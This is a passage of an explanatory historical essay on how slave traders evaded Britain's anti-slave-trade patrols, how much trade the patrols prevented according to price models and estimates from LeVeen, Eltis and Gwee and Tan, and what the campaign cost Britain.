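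Britain took a long time to follow the trade south. A House of Lords select committee reported in *The African Slave Trade* (1850) that the cruisers had worked only north of the equator from 1815 to 1839, while the trade to the south went on "with perfect security, and indeed protection". The committee was proud that slavers had abandoned all but 300 of the nearly 2,500 miles of coast between the equator and Cape Verde. But it was defending the squadron against people who wanted to withdraw it, and it did not ask how much of that trade had moved elsewhere. By 1850, eleven years of patrols in the south had not ended the trade there, which the committee blamed on the late start, a shortage of ships and the occasional connivance of officials in Portugal's colonies.

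### War near the slave ports

The trade's move also affected Africans who never saw a slave ship. Fenske and Kala tested whether Britain's abolition of its slave trade in 1807 led to more wars between Africans. They mapped 677 African conflicts between 1400 and 1900, each with at least 32 battle deaths. They then compared conflict within 1,000 km of a slave port with conflict 1,000 to 2,000 km away, before and after 1807.

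The average number of wars between Africans under way each year near the ports rose from 1.04 in the half-century before 1807 to 3.00 in the half-century after. Further away it rose from 0.04 to 0.06, so the increase near the ports was larger by 1.94 wars a year. Regressions that allow for trends and cover between 15 and 40 years on either side of 1807 give increases of 1.4 to 2.3. Fenske and Kala summarise this as a rough doubling. Most of the increase came from wars lasting longer, though new wars also became more frequent.

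The increase in wars was roughly twice as large in West-Central and South-East Africa, where slave exports grew, as in West Africa, where they fell. In the south, people fought to take captives for sale. In West Africa, rulers who had lived off the slave trade were losing income and used force to stay in power. They still wanted captives to use as soldiers and to trade for guns and horses. This explanation comes from other historians' work, because the list of wars does not record why each side fought. It is consistent with the smaller increase in areas suited to oil crops such as palm oil, which became West Africa's main agricultural export. Wars in those areas rose by only about 0.3 a year, compared with about 1.8 elsewhere near the ports.

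The timing is convincing because Fenske and Kala ran the same test on other years and found a break only around 1807. Wars between Africans and outsiders also did not increase in the same way. The size of the effect is less certain. Excluding South Africa reduces it to between 0.7 and 1.4 wars a year, and when they divide Africa by whether each modern country had a slave port, some estimates are statistically indistinguishable from zero.

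The more distant area is also a weak comparison, since the list includes almost no wars there. If Europeans had merely started recording twice as many African wars, the count would have risen by about one a year near the ports and by 0.04 further away, and most of the increase near the ports would have looked like an effect of the ban. Fenske and Kala checked for this by dropping wars near explorers' routes, and the increase remained. Their study measures the combined effect of the British and American bans and the enforcement that followed, so it cannot show how much of the violence the squadron caused.

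### Changing flags

Slavers had turned to the Portuguese flag after 1835, but by the time the Act of 1839 let the British navy seize Portuguese slave ships, many had already switched to other flags. *Blind Justice* (2017), a history of America's failure to stop its citizens' slaving, uses lists that British officials in Havana kept of ships leaving for Africa. In 1838, 41 of the 71 ships were Portuguese and 20 were American. In 1839, 26 of 59 were Portuguese and 23 were American, so the American share rose from 28 to 39 percent.

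The United States refused to let other navies search its ships, so a British officer had to leave a slave ship alone if its captain produced genuine American papers. This protection was most useful on the way to Africa, when the ship might already be carrying slaving equipment. Once captives were aboard, the American flag became dangerous for the crew, because American law treated slaving as piracy and punished it with death. Captains therefore kept the flag until just before they loaded the captives.

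Foote quoted official American papers that describe how slave traders used American ships and the American flag. Between July 1844 and October 1849, 93 American ships left Rio de Janeiro for Africa, and all but five were sold there and went on to carry captives. The sale took effect as the captives came out to the ship. The American captain and crew went ashore with the flag and papers, and Portuguese or Italian "passengers" who had come from Rio took over. If a British cruiser appeared, the captives were sent back to the beach, and the Americans returned to the ship and flew their flag until the cruiser left. This practice may explain why some ships that came before the court at St Helena had no papers.

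Some captains tried to switch back to their earlier flag after loading captives. The *Illinois*, of Gloucester, Massachusetts, showed American papers to a British officer at Ouidah and sailed three days later under a Spanish flag with captives aboard. The next morning it met another British warship and raised the American flag again. The captain did not trust this to protect him and ran the ship aground with the captives still inside.

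Slave traders undid much of what Britain had gained from the equipment clause by using the American flag. A slave ship that sailed to Africa as an American vessel and returned as a Spanish or stateless one ran little risk of British seizure until it had captives aboard, much as before 1835.

Nobody knows how many voyages used the flag this way. The voyage database lists 194 under the American flag between 1808 and 1861, which *Blind Justice* treats as a gross undercount. Henry Wise, the American minister in Brazil, wrote in 1845 that the trade there could not succeed "at all" without American citizens and their flag. Wise probably exaggerated, since other slavers sailed as Brazilians or with no flag.

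Some traders flew the American flag and also took a longer route. *The Camargo* (Machaqueiro, 2026) describes a brig that sailed under that flag around the Cape of Good Hope to Mozambique and landed more than 500 captives in Brazil in 1852. The United States hanged its captain, Nathaniel Gordon of Portland, Maine, ten years later for another slaving voyage.

### Why the US Africa Squadron did so little

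In 1842 Britain and the United States agreed that each would keep warships carrying at least 80 guns in total on the African coast and enforce its own laws against its own ships. In principle, American officers would search the American ships that British officers could not. But the American force intercepted only 36 suspected slavers between 1844 and 1861, according to the USS Constitution Museum's *U.S. Navy Africa Squadron (1853-1855)*.

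The US Navy's West Africa squadron did little to suppress the slave trade, partly because of its orders. According to *The US Navy and West Africa, 1843-1857* (2008), its main duty was to protect American trade and keep the British from interfering with American ships. Slavery divided the country too deeply for the government to make suppression the priority. Between 1843 and 1850 the squadron had between two and six ships and often fell short of 80 guns, and the war with Mexico drew ships away.

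The squadron was also poorly placed and poorly equipped. Its base was at Porto Praya in the Cape Verde islands, almost 1,000 miles from the nearest edge of the cruising ground. Officers preferred it because they thought the mainland air caused fever. In 1853 the frigate *Constitution* caught the *H. N. Gambrill* near the Congo, after officers noticed the *Gambrill*'s missing bulkheads and excessive provisions and its cook admitted that it was on a slaving voyage. But the squadron's commodore, Isaac Mayo, told the Navy Department that the *Constitution* was the wrong ship for the work, because slavers could recognise its tall rig from far off.

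American law also hindered suppression. An attorney general ruled that selling a ship to a slave trader for delivery in Africa was not aiding the slave trade, and this protected ship sales at Rio. In 1850 the *Perry* caught a slaver that was about to load 1,800 people. A New York court released the slaver's captain on bail, which it later cut to $3,000, and he paid it and disappeared.

Foote tried to make the arrangement work by cruising alongside a British steamer, so that one ship or the other could search a slaver flying either country's flag. The US government had earlier cancelled an agreement under which British officers would hold suspicious American ships until an American warship arrived, and had rebuked the officer who made it.

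The American squadron's results improved late, when the navy sent steamers and moved the base to Luanda in Angola. It made 15 of its 36 interceptions in the two years from 1859 to 1861, about seven a year, compared with fewer than two a year before. This suggests that steamers and a base closer to the trade would have helped much earlier if the government had wanted them. Even so, the trade to Cuba continued. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Anti-Slave Trade Patrols* attributes the growth of the slave trade in the 1850s to high demand in Latin America, which by then meant Cuba, since Brazil had closed its market. The British did not get permission to search American ships until the treaty of 1862, 24 years after the Havana lists show heavy use of the American flag.

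### Barracoons and faster ships

When the trade was legal, a ship could sail along the coast, selling goods and buying captives a few at a time. Foote explained that the risk of capture ended this practice. Dealers on shore began to collect a full cargo of people in barracoons, guarded pens near the beach, so that a ship could come in when no cruiser was in sight, load within hours and leave.

A warship far out at sea would often miss a slaver loading captives on the coast. Almost every naval witness told the House of Lords committee that cruisers should stay close inshore to stop slavers from loading. But the Admiralty had never set a method, and each new commodore had to learn the coast for himself. The committee also criticised the bounty system, which paid officers by the number of captives aboard the ships they seized. This gave them a reason to let a slaver load before seizing it, although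 the committee doubted that British officers did so.

Britain's most direct answer was to destroy the barracoons. The committee's witnesses agreed that burning them, with the trade goods stored there, hurt the trade more than anything else. But after Denman's raid at Gallinas in 1840, the government's legal advice and the traders' lawsuit discouraged other officers from doing the same until 1848. By 1850 the committee could report that the trade at Gallinas was "entirely rooted out", mainly with the help of the surrounding peoples. It thought an agent on shore and a single cruiser could keep the trade from returning. Burning barracoons depended on treaties with local rulers, however, so it was much less useful in Angola, where the Portuguese governed several of the main ports.

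Traders also bought faster ships. The committee accepted that the squadron had caused this but denied that it had made the crossing worse. Some witnesses thought that traders would go back to poorer vessels if the cruisers left. The navy had long used captured slave ships, yet in 1850 the committee found the squadron's ships "unfit and ill-equipped". It asked for smaller vessels, many of them screw steamers that could cruise under sail and save their engines for a chase.

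### Equipment, money and shared risk

The equipment clause made it risky for a slave ship to carry its own slaving equipment, so traders sent it in other ships. In 1844 the American minister in Brazil reported that traders there were chartering American vessels to take out the equipment and the goods to buy captives with. Such a vessel could pass for an ordinary merchant ship, and the British could not search it. The slave ship could then arrive with less incriminating evidence aboard. Foote described a similar disguise, in which a slave ship carried a lawful cargo that matched its manifest and had all its papers in order.

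Around 1850 the American naval commander on the Brazil station seized three ships as they left Rio for Africa under the American flag. An official report from Brazil said that the slave dealers were considerably alarmed. It is impossible to tell whether such seizures would have worked for long, because the Brazilian government itself began to suppress the trade at about the same time.

Investors spread the remaining risk by buying shares in several voyages. Suppose the navy catches one ship in four, close to the rate Domingues da Silva and colleagues found for all ventures after 1807. A merchant who puts all his money into one ship has a 25 percent chance of losing it. If he buys a tenth of each of ten ships, and the captures are independent, his chance of losing more than half his money is about 2 percent. A single capture no longer ruins him, but he still loses a quarter of his money on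 average and needs the same high prices to cover the loss.

John Harris's *Circuits of wealth, circuits of sorrow* (2016) describes how the trade was financed in its last phase, from 1850 to 1866. When Brazil closed to the slave trade, some of the merchants who had supplied it moved to New York, where they could buy American ships, and worked with partners in Cuba, Portugal and Africa. British bans on lending to slavers did not reach these merchants or their partners. According to Fenske and Kala, even in the early years the withdrawal of British credit and goods had only a minor effect on other countries' slave trades.

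### Which changes kept the trade large

The trade had largely recovered by the 1820s, when Spain had not yet accepted the equipment clause and few slavers needed the American flag. Most of that recovery therefore came from merchants of other nations taking over and from loading captives south of the equator, where it was still legal. Later, when Britain gained new powers, slavers changed flags, which helped maintain the volume of the trade.

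The other methods made voyages safer for traders but added costs. Dealers had to feed and guard people in the barracoons, sometimes for weeks, and traders had to charter a second ship to send equipment separately. They recovered some of this cost because a slaver that loaded in hours spent less time on the coast. Nobody has measured the effect of each method separately, so the table classes them by their most likely effect.

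| Adaptation | Countermeasure | Delay | Did it work? | Likely effect on the trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loading south of the equator | Regular patrols there from 1839 | 24 years from 1815 | Partly; trade continued in 1850 | Restored volume |
| Portuguese flag | British Act of 1839 | 4 years from 1835 | Yes, but traders changed flags again | Restored volume |
| American flag | US squadron from 1843; treaty of 1862 | 5 and 24 years from 1838 | The squadron did little; the treaty closed the gap | Restored volume |
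| Barracoons | Burning them, clearly lawful from 1848 | 8 years after the Gallinas raid | Yes, where local rulers agreed | Raised costs |
| Faster ships | Captured slavers, then steamers | Still incomplete in 1850 | Partly | Raised costs |
| Equipment sent separately | American seizures at Rio, about 1850 | About 15 years from 1835 | Unclear; Brazil closed soon after | Raised costs |
| Shares in several voyages | British bans on lending | None reached foreign investors | No | Spread losses without reducing them |

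## How much trade the patrols prevented: prices and statistical estimates

Because capture records cannot measure deterrence, historians have used prices to estimate how many voyages the patrols prevented. A merchant who expected to lose some of his ships needed a higher price for the captives he landed, and at a higher price planters in Cuba and Brazil bought fewer people. From the size of the price rise and the way buyers and sellers reacted to it, an economist can estimate how large the trade would have been without the patrols. Published estimates of the reduction range from about 200,000 to 660,000 people.

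### What a trader had to charge

Let C be everything a trader spends per captive on a voyage, including the ship, the crew and the purchase in Africa. Suppose the navy takes a share p of his voyages and he loses everything on those. Only the remaining share, 1 − p, brings in any money, so he breaks even at a selling price P where

(1 − p) × P = C, which gives P = C/(1 − p).

The difference between P and C is the risk premium, the extra price a smuggler must receive to cover expected losses from seizure. Losing 10 percent of voyages raises the break-even price by 11 percent, losing 20 percent raises it by 25 percent, and losing half doubles it. The premium grows faster than the loss rate: an increase in losses from 10 to 20 percent adds 14 percentage points to the premium, while an increase from 50 to 60 percent adds 50.

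The formula should use the interdiction rate for ships, because an owner also loses money on a ship seized empty. Cruisers stopped 22 to 25 percent of slaving ventures after 1807, and at 22 percent the formula gives a premium of 28 percent. This is probably too high, since two thirds of the ships seized had no captives aboard. If the owner had sent his trade goods in another vessel, he lost the ship but could still use the goods.

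Suppose shipping and purchase each cost $100 per captive, and each ship has room for one captive. Out of 100 ships, the navy stops 15 before they load and seven afterwards. The owners pay for 100 passages and buy 85 captives, spending $18,500, but sell only 78. To break even, they need $237 for each person, compared with $200 if there were no patrols. The premium is 19 percent, whereas it would be 28 percent if the navy stopped all 22 ships after loading.

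Other factors raise the true figure again. The formula leaves out what traders spent on barracoons, second ships and bribes to avoid capture, and a merchant who disliked risk would want more than his break-even price. The 22 percent rate is also an average that includes the legal trade, so traders who broke an enforceable ban faced a higher rate.

### How much the trade shrank, and who paid

How much a risk premium shrinks the trade depends on elasticities, which measure how strongly quantities respond to prices. If planters' demand and African supply each have an elasticity of 1, a 10 percent rise in the price planters pay cuts their purchases by 10 percent, and a 10 percent fall in the price on the African coast cuts the number of people dealers offer for sale by 10 percent.

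Suppose that before the patrols a captive sells for $100 on the African coast, shipping costs another $100, and planters pay $200. The navy then starts capturing 10 percent of voyages. If African dealers still received $100, planters would have to pay $222. They would buy fewer people at that price, so dealers accept less. If the elasticities of planters' demand and dealers' supply are both 1, planters end up paying about $214, dealers receive about $93, and the trade falls by 7 percent. Planters bear two thirds of the added cost and African dealers one third, while the shipper breaks even as before.

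The table repeats the calculation with other elasticities. It treats supply and demand as straight lines and ignores the difference between the number of people bought in Africa and the number landed.

| Elasticity of planters' demand | Elasticity of African supply | Price in the Americas | Price on the African coast | Fall in the trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | $217 | $96 | 4% |
| 1 | 1 | $214 | $93 | 7% |
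| 2 | 1 | $211 | $89 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 35 | $222 | $100 | 6% |
| 1 | 35 | $222 | $100 | 11% |
| 2 | 35 | $222 | $99 | 22% |

The same patrols could therefore have cut the trade by 4 percent or by 22 percent, depending on the supply elasticity. The table uses elasticities of 1 and 35, which *Guns-for-Slaves* (Whatley 2008) gives as the lowest and highest that economic historians have published. Philip Curtin and Phillip LeVeen each estimated about 1 in 1975, and Henry Gemery and Jan Hogendorn estimated 35 in 1977.

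Whatley considers all of these estimates weak, because they come from simple correlations between price and quantity over long periods and assume that African supply conditions stayed the same. Between 1650 and 1750 the number of people leaving Africa tripled while the price hardly rose. That could mean that supply was very elastic, or that something other than price steadily increased the number of captives. Whatley's own statistics for the eighteenth-century British trade suggest that gunpowder had this effect, since more captives left Africa when British ships delivered more of it. An elasticity that mixes the effect of price with other causes is a poor guide to how dealers would have reacted to a fall in price after 1807.

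In LeVeen's model of supply, as Whatley describes it, a captor can sell a captive for export or to a local buyer. When the export price falls, local buyers take more of the captives and fewer reach the coast. African owners used enslaved people as porters, gold miners, farm workers and soldiers. Some of the people whom the patrols kept off slave ships would therefore have remained enslaved in Africa, though others would have escaped capture.

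Demand in the Americas was meanwhile growing for reasons unrelated to the navy. A review of Eltis's *Economic Growth and the Ending of the Transatlantic Slave Trade* (1987) in The New York Review of Books reports that British sugar consumption rose by 80 percent between 1785 and 1805, even as the price of sugar rose. If demand for captives grows by a few percent a year, it offsets a 7 percent fall in the trade within a few years. The volume of trade could therefore have stayed steady even if the patrols were partly effective.

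### Prices on the African coast

If the patrols made slaving more expensive, traders should have offset part of the added cost by paying less for captives on the African coast. In *British Abolition and its Impact on Slave Prices Along the Atlantic Coast*, Lovejoy and Richardson (1995) adjusted prices for changes in the cost of the goods that traders bartered for captives. Real prices fell sharply in West Africa between 1807 and 1820 but held steady in West-Central Africa. After 1820 they rose strongly in both regions, and between 1830 and 1850 they were generally close to their levels of 1783 to 1807. These findings challenged historians' long-held belief that prices fell substantially and permanently after Britain abolished its own trade.

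Those earlier levels were already high. Whatley puts the average real price that British merchants paid at about £5 a person until the middle of the eighteenth century and £25 to £30 by the end of the century. After more than two decades of patrols, African dealers were again receiving close to the highest prices in the history of the trade.

The price of captives in West Africa fell early on both because British traders stopped buying and because of the patrols, while legal Portuguese and Brazilian buying supported prices in West-Central Africa. Fenske and Kala say prices rose outside West Africa after 1807, but Lovejoy and Richardson date the rise in West-Central Africa to after 1820.

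According to Gwyn's 1992 review essay, *The Economies of the Transatlantic Slave Trade*, Eltis found in his 1987 book that slave prices in Africa tended to decline through much of the period of suppression. The New York Review of Books describes them as relatively low and stable. Neither description fits easily with a strong rise after 1820.

The two series most likely differ because they measure different things. Industrialisation was making British cloth and other trade goods much cheaper. Suppose a dealer first asks for 100 yards of cloth when it costs a shilling a yard, and later for 150 yards when it costs sixpence. The amount of cloth has risen by half, but its cost to the trader has fallen from 100 shillings to 75. Lovejoy and Richardson's adjustment would show a rise, while a series in money would show a fall.

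Both measures are useful for judging the patrols. An African dealer cared about how much cloth, gunpowder or tobacco he received, and by that measure his incentive to sell had recovered by the 1830s. The trader cared about money, and cheaper goods lowered his costs while the navy raised them. British credit helped him too. Gwyn reports that British merchants kept accepting foreign slave traders' bills until the 1860s, and Parliament never outlawed this form of credit. Britain's factories and merchants therefore offset some of the risk premium that its navy imposed.

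### Prices in the Americas

Prices in the Americas rose much further. In Gwyn's summary of Eltis's figures, they moved in cycles. They were usually twice their 1815–20 level in 1826–30, 1836–40 and 1866–70, and peaked at three and a half times that level in 1846–50. These averages combine several markets, mainly Cuba and Brazil, so they cannot show whether prices in the two countries moved together. The 1866–70 figure must be essentially Cuban, because the Brazilian market had closed by then.

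Gwyn explains why the gap between the price of captives on the African coast and the price planters paid was central to British policy. Consuming countries could in theory have ended the trade by taxing sugar and coffee so heavily that planters no longer needed more workers, but this required more international cooperation than existed. Britain could also have tried to make captives too expensive in Africa, but it did not control West African dealers. It could use its navy to make the crossing more expensive. If the plan worked, planters would pay more, dealers would receive less, and the difference would cover lost ships and the cost of evading patrols.

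The gap between the price of captives in Africa and their price in the Americas widened, and the African price became a smaller share of the American one. Growing demand alone would not normally have this effect. If planters only wanted more workers, competing traders would bid up the price in Africa as well, and the gap would stay close to the cost of the voyage. Something was making it more expensive to transport captives across the Atlantic, or keeping competitors out of the trade.

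The navy's captures can account for only part of the price increase. Under the break-even formula, the navy would have had to take half of all voyages for losses alone to double the price, and 71 percent to raise it to three and a half times its earlier level. It actually captured less than a quarter of the ships. The rest of the increase had to cover faster ships, longer waits, bribes to officials in Cuba and Brazil, and perhaps large profits for the few firms that knew how to run an illegal trade.

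Several of these costs came from bans in the buying countries as well as from the patrols. An official in Havana could demand a bribe because Spanish law had banned the trade since 1820, even though Spain rarely enforced the law. The widening gap is therefore best treated as an upper limit on what the patrols added to traders' costs.

Prices and volumes together give a better idea of when enforcement mattered. According to Eltis's figures in Gwyn, slave ships landed an average of 53,400 people a year between 1811 and 1820, 59,500 in the 1820s, 55,200 in the 1830s and 43,300 in the 1840s. Prices and landings both rose in the 1820s, which is consistent with growing demand. In the 1840s prices peaked while average landings were 22 percent lower than in the 1830s, which is consistent with captives having become harder to deliver. Britain also had its widest legal powers and its largest squadron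 in that decade.

The evidence for the 1840s is suggestive but not conclusive. A ten-year average can hide a slump followed by a boom, and Gwyn notes that by 1850 the Admiralty was thoroughly discouraged because the trade was plainly still prospering. Planters who expected the trade to close soon might also have paid more in order to buy early. Planters never stopped finding it worthwhile to import people. According to Eltis, the trade would have ended for economic reasons only if the American price had fallen below the cost of enslaving, transporting and distributing captives, and it never did.

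High prices put some buyers out of the market. Gwyn reports Eltis's argument that the navy, by forcing up slave prices, helped make Puerto Rican sugar uncompetitive with Cuban sugar. Puerto Rico also had free peasants who could grow tobacco and coffee for export. A risk premium affects buyers with thin profits or an alternative to slave labour, like Puerto Rico's planters, much more than it affects the most productive plantations, which in these years were in Cuba and southern Brazil.

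### The estimates of LeVeen and Eltis

LeVeen's *British Slave Trade Suppression Policies, 1821–1865* (1977) contains the largest estimate of the patrols' effect. According to Burroughs, LeVeen calculated that they spared 660,000 Africans the Atlantic crossing. Since 3.2 million people were still embarked after 1807, this would mean the patrols reduced the trade by about 17 percent. If the whole effect fell within 1821–1865, when roughly 1.74 million people were landed, the reduction was closer to 27 percent. Burroughs refers readers to LeVeen's own discussion of the figure's reliability.

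Eltis's 1987 book gives a much lower total. According to The New York Review of Books, he used an analysis of supply and demand to estimate that slavers would have shipped about 290,000 more people across the Atlantic without British naval, diplomatic and ideological pressure. Slavers landed about 2.25 million people between 1811 and 1860, so by this estimate British pressure reduced the trade by about 11 percent. Burroughs also cites a later figure from Eltis of 213,000 people for the period after 1830.

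The two estimates differ by more than their totals suggest, because LeVeen's 660,000 is for the patrols alone, while Eltis's 290,000 covers the patrols and everything else Britain did to foreign slave traders. They cannot both be right unless the rest of the campaign increased the trade, because the patrols alone should not have had more than twice the effect of the whole campaign.

The model from the start of this section shows how Eltis and LeVeen could have reached such different answers from similar capture records. With both elasticities at 1 and 22 percent of voyages captured, the trade falls by 17 percent if every seizure costs the owner everything, and by 12 percent if owners of ships seized empty lose only the shipping. If every seizure is a total loss but planters' demand has an elasticity of 0.5, the trade falls by 11 percent. With demand elasticity still at 1 and an African supply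 elasticity of 35, it falls by 28 percent. The price data reveal little about these assumptions, yet varying them is enough to produce the whole difference between Eltis's and LeVeen's estimates.

Estimates of the trade's size have also risen. In 1987 Eltis used a figure of about 2.74 million people exported between 1808 and 1867, and more recent estimates put the number at about 3.2 million. If British pressure reduced the trade by the same percentage, his estimated reduction of 290,000 people would become about 340,000, which is still only about half of LeVeen's total.

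Eltis also estimated that if Britain had not banned its own slave trade, at least 250,000 more people would have been taken to the Americas between 1811 and 1830. This figure cannot simply be added to the 290,000. British planters would have bid against Cubans and Brazilians for captives and competed with them in selling sugar, so some British purchases would have replaced Cuban and Brazilian ones.

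| Author | What the counterfactual removes | Years | More people shipped | Reduction in the trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeVeen (1977) | The patrols | Book covers 1821–1865 | 660,000 | 17–27% |
| Eltis (1987) | British naval, diplomatic and ideological pressure | 1811–1860 | 290,000 | 11% |
| Eltis (1987) | Britain's ban on its own trade | 1811–1830 | At least 250,000 | At least 18% |
| Eltis, cited by Burroughs | British suppression | After 1830 | 213,000 | About 16% |

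The percentages are rough because each divides the estimated reduction in the trade by the actual trade plus that reduction, and the counts of the actual trade come from different editions of the data.

The estimate of how much trade was prevented could be much larger if the comparison is with a world without abolition. Eltis made this comparison in a 2009 article (abstract in the journal issue introduced by Miller 2009). Demand for labour in the Americas grew strongly after 1807. Eltis argues that without the ideological and diplomatic campaign against the trade, the great inflow of people to the nineteenth-century Americas might well have been enslaved Africans, carried mostly on American and British ships. He also finds that attempts at suppression caused the main swings in the trade's annual volume after 1807, whereas wars had caused most of the earlier swings.

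This is consistent with his estimate of 290,000, which measures how much British pressure held back other countries' trade after Britain and the United States had left it. The 2009 article compares the actual trade with what it would have been if the two countries had never left. The patrols account for only a small part of that difference, so the larger number is little evidence of how well they worked.

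### Patrols compared with Brazil's law of 1850

The trade fell most sharply after Brazil, its largest market, passed a new law against it in 1850 and the market closed. Landings dropped by two thirds, from 43,300 a year in the 1840s to 14,100 in the 1850s. At the 1840s rate, about 292,000 more people would have been landed in the 1850s, which is almost exactly Eltis's total for fifty years of British pressure. If Britain deserved full credit for the closure, almost none of his total could be credited to the earlier years of patrols.

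In *The Long Campaign* (*Explorations in Economic History*, 2025), Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan assembled new archival data on the patrols and compared supply-side enforcement, which tries to stop captives on the way to buyers, with demand-side change, which includes an importing country's enforcement of its own ban. A summary in Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) calls the patrols "at best only modestly successful" at reducing the trade and attributes the big reduction to Brazil's law. The summary gives no number of people spared, so Gwee and Tan's result cannot be placed precisely between those of Eltis and LeVeen.

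A modest effect is consistent with Eltis's 11 percent, but harder to reconcile with LeVeen's figure if that figure applies only to the years after 1820. The size of the Brazilian market also makes it plausible that the law had a large effect. By the middle of the century, nearly 80 percent of transatlantic slave voyages sailed under Brazilian or Portuguese flags, according to Marginal Revolution. Patrols reduced sales by raising the price of each captive somewhat, while a government that enforced its import ban could remove most of the buyers at once.

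Any study that compares the number of cruisers with the number of slave voyages has to account for reverse causation, because the Admiralty sent more ships when there was more slaving. If each extra cruiser prevented two voyages a year, but the Admiralty added a cruiser whenever the trade grew by ten voyages, the records would show cruisers and voyages rising together. Someone who ignored the Admiralty's decisions might conclude that the patrols were useless or even harmful. This bias makes patrols look less effective than they were, so an estimate that shows a modest effect may be too low.

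The best way around the problem would be to study times when the number of cruisers changed for reasons unrelated to the slave trade, such as a war elsewhere. Such times may be hard to find because, according to Marginal Revolution, the navy kept ships off West Africa even during the Napoleonic, Opium and Crimean wars.

Changes in the law also make the patrols' effect hard to estimate. In 1839 Britain gave its navy power over Portuguese slavers and began regular patrols south of the equator, so it is hard to separate the effect of more ships there from the effect of their new legal powers. The Aberdeen Act of 1845 raises the same problem because it came just before the squadron reached its peak. Patrols may also have worked much better under some treaties than others, and a single average for the whole period would then hide the years when they were most effective.

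Local changes in Africa can also make the patrols look more effective than they were. The House of Lords committee credited the squadron with clearing most of the northern coast of slave trading, but Gwyn reports that Eltis attributes the decline in parts of West Africa to local conditions. In Upper Guinea, for example, peanut exports grew rapidly in the late 1830s and soon earned more than the slave trade. New exports did not always displace the slave trade, however. In the Bight of Benin, palm oil and slave exports "functioned comfortably together" for years.

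Slave prices in Africa are hard to measure because they depend on what a bundle of cloth, guns and spirits was worth, and illegal traders had good reason to hide what they paid. Lovejoy and Richardson's study ends in 1850, just as the Brazilian market closed, so it cannot show whether African prices then collapsed. The supply elasticities mostly describe an older, legal trade. LeVeen and Eltis needed estimates of supply and demand to reach their totals. Gwee and Tan could compare patrols and the trade more directly, but reverse causation is a greater problem for their method.

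In the 1850s the slave trade to Cuba grew while the trade to Brazil ended, even though ships bound for both faced the same squadron off Africa. If the African patrols had been the main cause of the Brazilian trade's end, the Cuban trade should have declined too. The closure of Brazil may even have helped Cuban buyers by removing their chief competitors for captives.

This comparison rules out the African patrols as the main cause, but it does not separate the effect of Brazil's law from that of British naval action in Brazil. The navy attacked inside Brazilian harbours in 1850 and did nothing similar in Cuba, so a statistical comparison of the trade before and after that year attributes the effect of those attacks to the law too. According to the Marginal Revolution summary, Gwee and Tan recognise that British pressure on Brazil through the Aberdeen Act helped bring the law about.

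## What the campaign cost and why Britain kept paying

Suppressing the slave trade took British money and lives and caused quarrels with other powers. *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), by the political scientists Kaufmann and Pape, gives the most widely quoted estimate of the cost, 1.78 percent of national income a year from 1808 to 1867, and calls the campaign the most expensive international moral effort in modern history. But the navy, the courts and the diplomats account for only 0.05 percentage points of this. Most of the rest is lost business and higher sugar prices that resulted from Britain banning its own slave trade and freeing the slaves in its colonies.

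### What the 1.78 percent contains

The table sets each of Kaufmann and Pape's estimates beside the British policy most directly responsible for the loss.

| Source of loss | Percent of national income a year | Policy mainly responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Naval, legal and diplomatic costs | 0.05 | Suppression campaign |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09 | Emancipation in British colonies |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08 | Britain's own ban and emancipation |
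| Slave trade, including supplies to slave traders | 0.55 | Britain's own ban |
| Reduced exports to West Africa | 0.17 | Britain's own ban |
| Reduced exports to the British West Indies | 0.54 | Britain's own ban and emancipation |
| Sugar-carrying trade | 0.23 | Britain's own ban and emancipation |
| Higher sugar prices for British consumers | 0.24 | Emancipation and sugar duties |
| Sum of the lines | 1.95 | |
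| Total as printed | 1.78 | |

The lines add up to 1.95 percent, which is 0.17 percentage points more than the table's total. The difference equals the line for exports to West Africa. Kaufmann and Pape do not explain it. They may have left that line out of the total to avoid counting the same goods twice, since the line above it already includes supplies to slave traders, or they may have made a mistake. They cite "Kaufmann and Pape 1999" as the source of the table, but their reference list has no such work, so readers cannot check the calculation.

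Britain would have borne nearly all of these losses even if it had never sent a warship to Africa. The patrols may have reduced some of them, because they made captives more expensive for the Cuban and Brazilian planters who competed with British colonies.

The sugar line shows that the table includes costs beyond those of the patrols. Kaufmann and Pape estimate that duties protecting colonial sugar cost British consumers £5 million to £5.5 million a year from 1835 to 1846. They also put the national debt in 1833 at £800 million, about 225 percent of a year's output, which implies a national income of about £356 million. Averaged over sixty years, the extra cost of sugar was about 0.27 percent of that income, enough to account for the whole line. Parliament could have removed the duties while keeping every patrol ship in place, and it began removing them in 1846.

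The estimates for lost trade may also be too high. If they measure the value of lost sales, they overstate the loss of income, because merchants and workers who gave up one trade could move to another. Even so, British West Indian sugar production fell by nearly 25 percent in the 35 years after 1807, while production in competing slave economies more than tripled. In 1805 British colonies produced 55 percent of the world's sugar, and their share was rising. This counts against the historian Eric Williams's 1944 argument that the sugar colonies were already in decline and that abolition served British capitalism, which Kaufmann and Pape regard as discredited.

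The campaign was uniquely expensive only if these losses count. Kaufmann and Pape compare their total with foreign aid given without commercial conditions, which averaged 0.23 percent of national output in rich countries between 1975 and 1996. The direct cost of suppression was 0.05 percent, less than a quarter of that.

People also often compare the cost of suppression with Britain's earlier profits from the slave trade. Alan Lester, who wrote an essay against a proposed memorial to the squadron in Portsmouth, quotes Eltis's finding that in absolute terms Britain spent almost as much on suppression between 1816 and 1862 as it had made from the trade in the same number of years before 1807. Eltis added that the profits had been a larger share of national income. The profits in this comparison also cover only the last 46 years of a trade that Britons had run for about two centuries.

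### Money and ships

In the early 1830s, 0.05 percent of national income was about £180,000 a year, or £11 million over sixty years. The true total would be somewhat higher because the economy grew. Politicians at the time used much larger figures. In a Commons debate in March 1850, recorded in Hansard's *Slave Trade*, William Hutt, the campaign's leading critic in Parliament, said the campaign cost £700,000 a year and had already cost £25 million. Another MP, Anstey, put the cost at £1 million a year. Sir Robert Inglis, who supported the squadron, replied with an official figure of £301,623 for 1846–47, including wages, coal and wear on machinery.

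Hutt's and Inglis's figures differ partly because they counted different ships. Inglis's figure was for the African squadron, which had 26 ships in 1850, while Hutt counted 39 or 40 by including those off South America and in the West Indies. Scaling Inglis's figure up to 40 ships gives about £460,000, so the extra ships explain less than half of the gap. Hutt's total of £25 million looks too high even by his own annual figure of £700,000, which comes to less than £22 million over 31 years. The squadron was also far smaller for much of that time.

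Inglis also pointed out that Britain would need ten or twelve ships on the coast to protect lawful trade even if it stopped chasing slavers. If twelve of the 26 ships had stayed and all cost the same, withdrawing the other 14 would have saved only about £160,000 a year.

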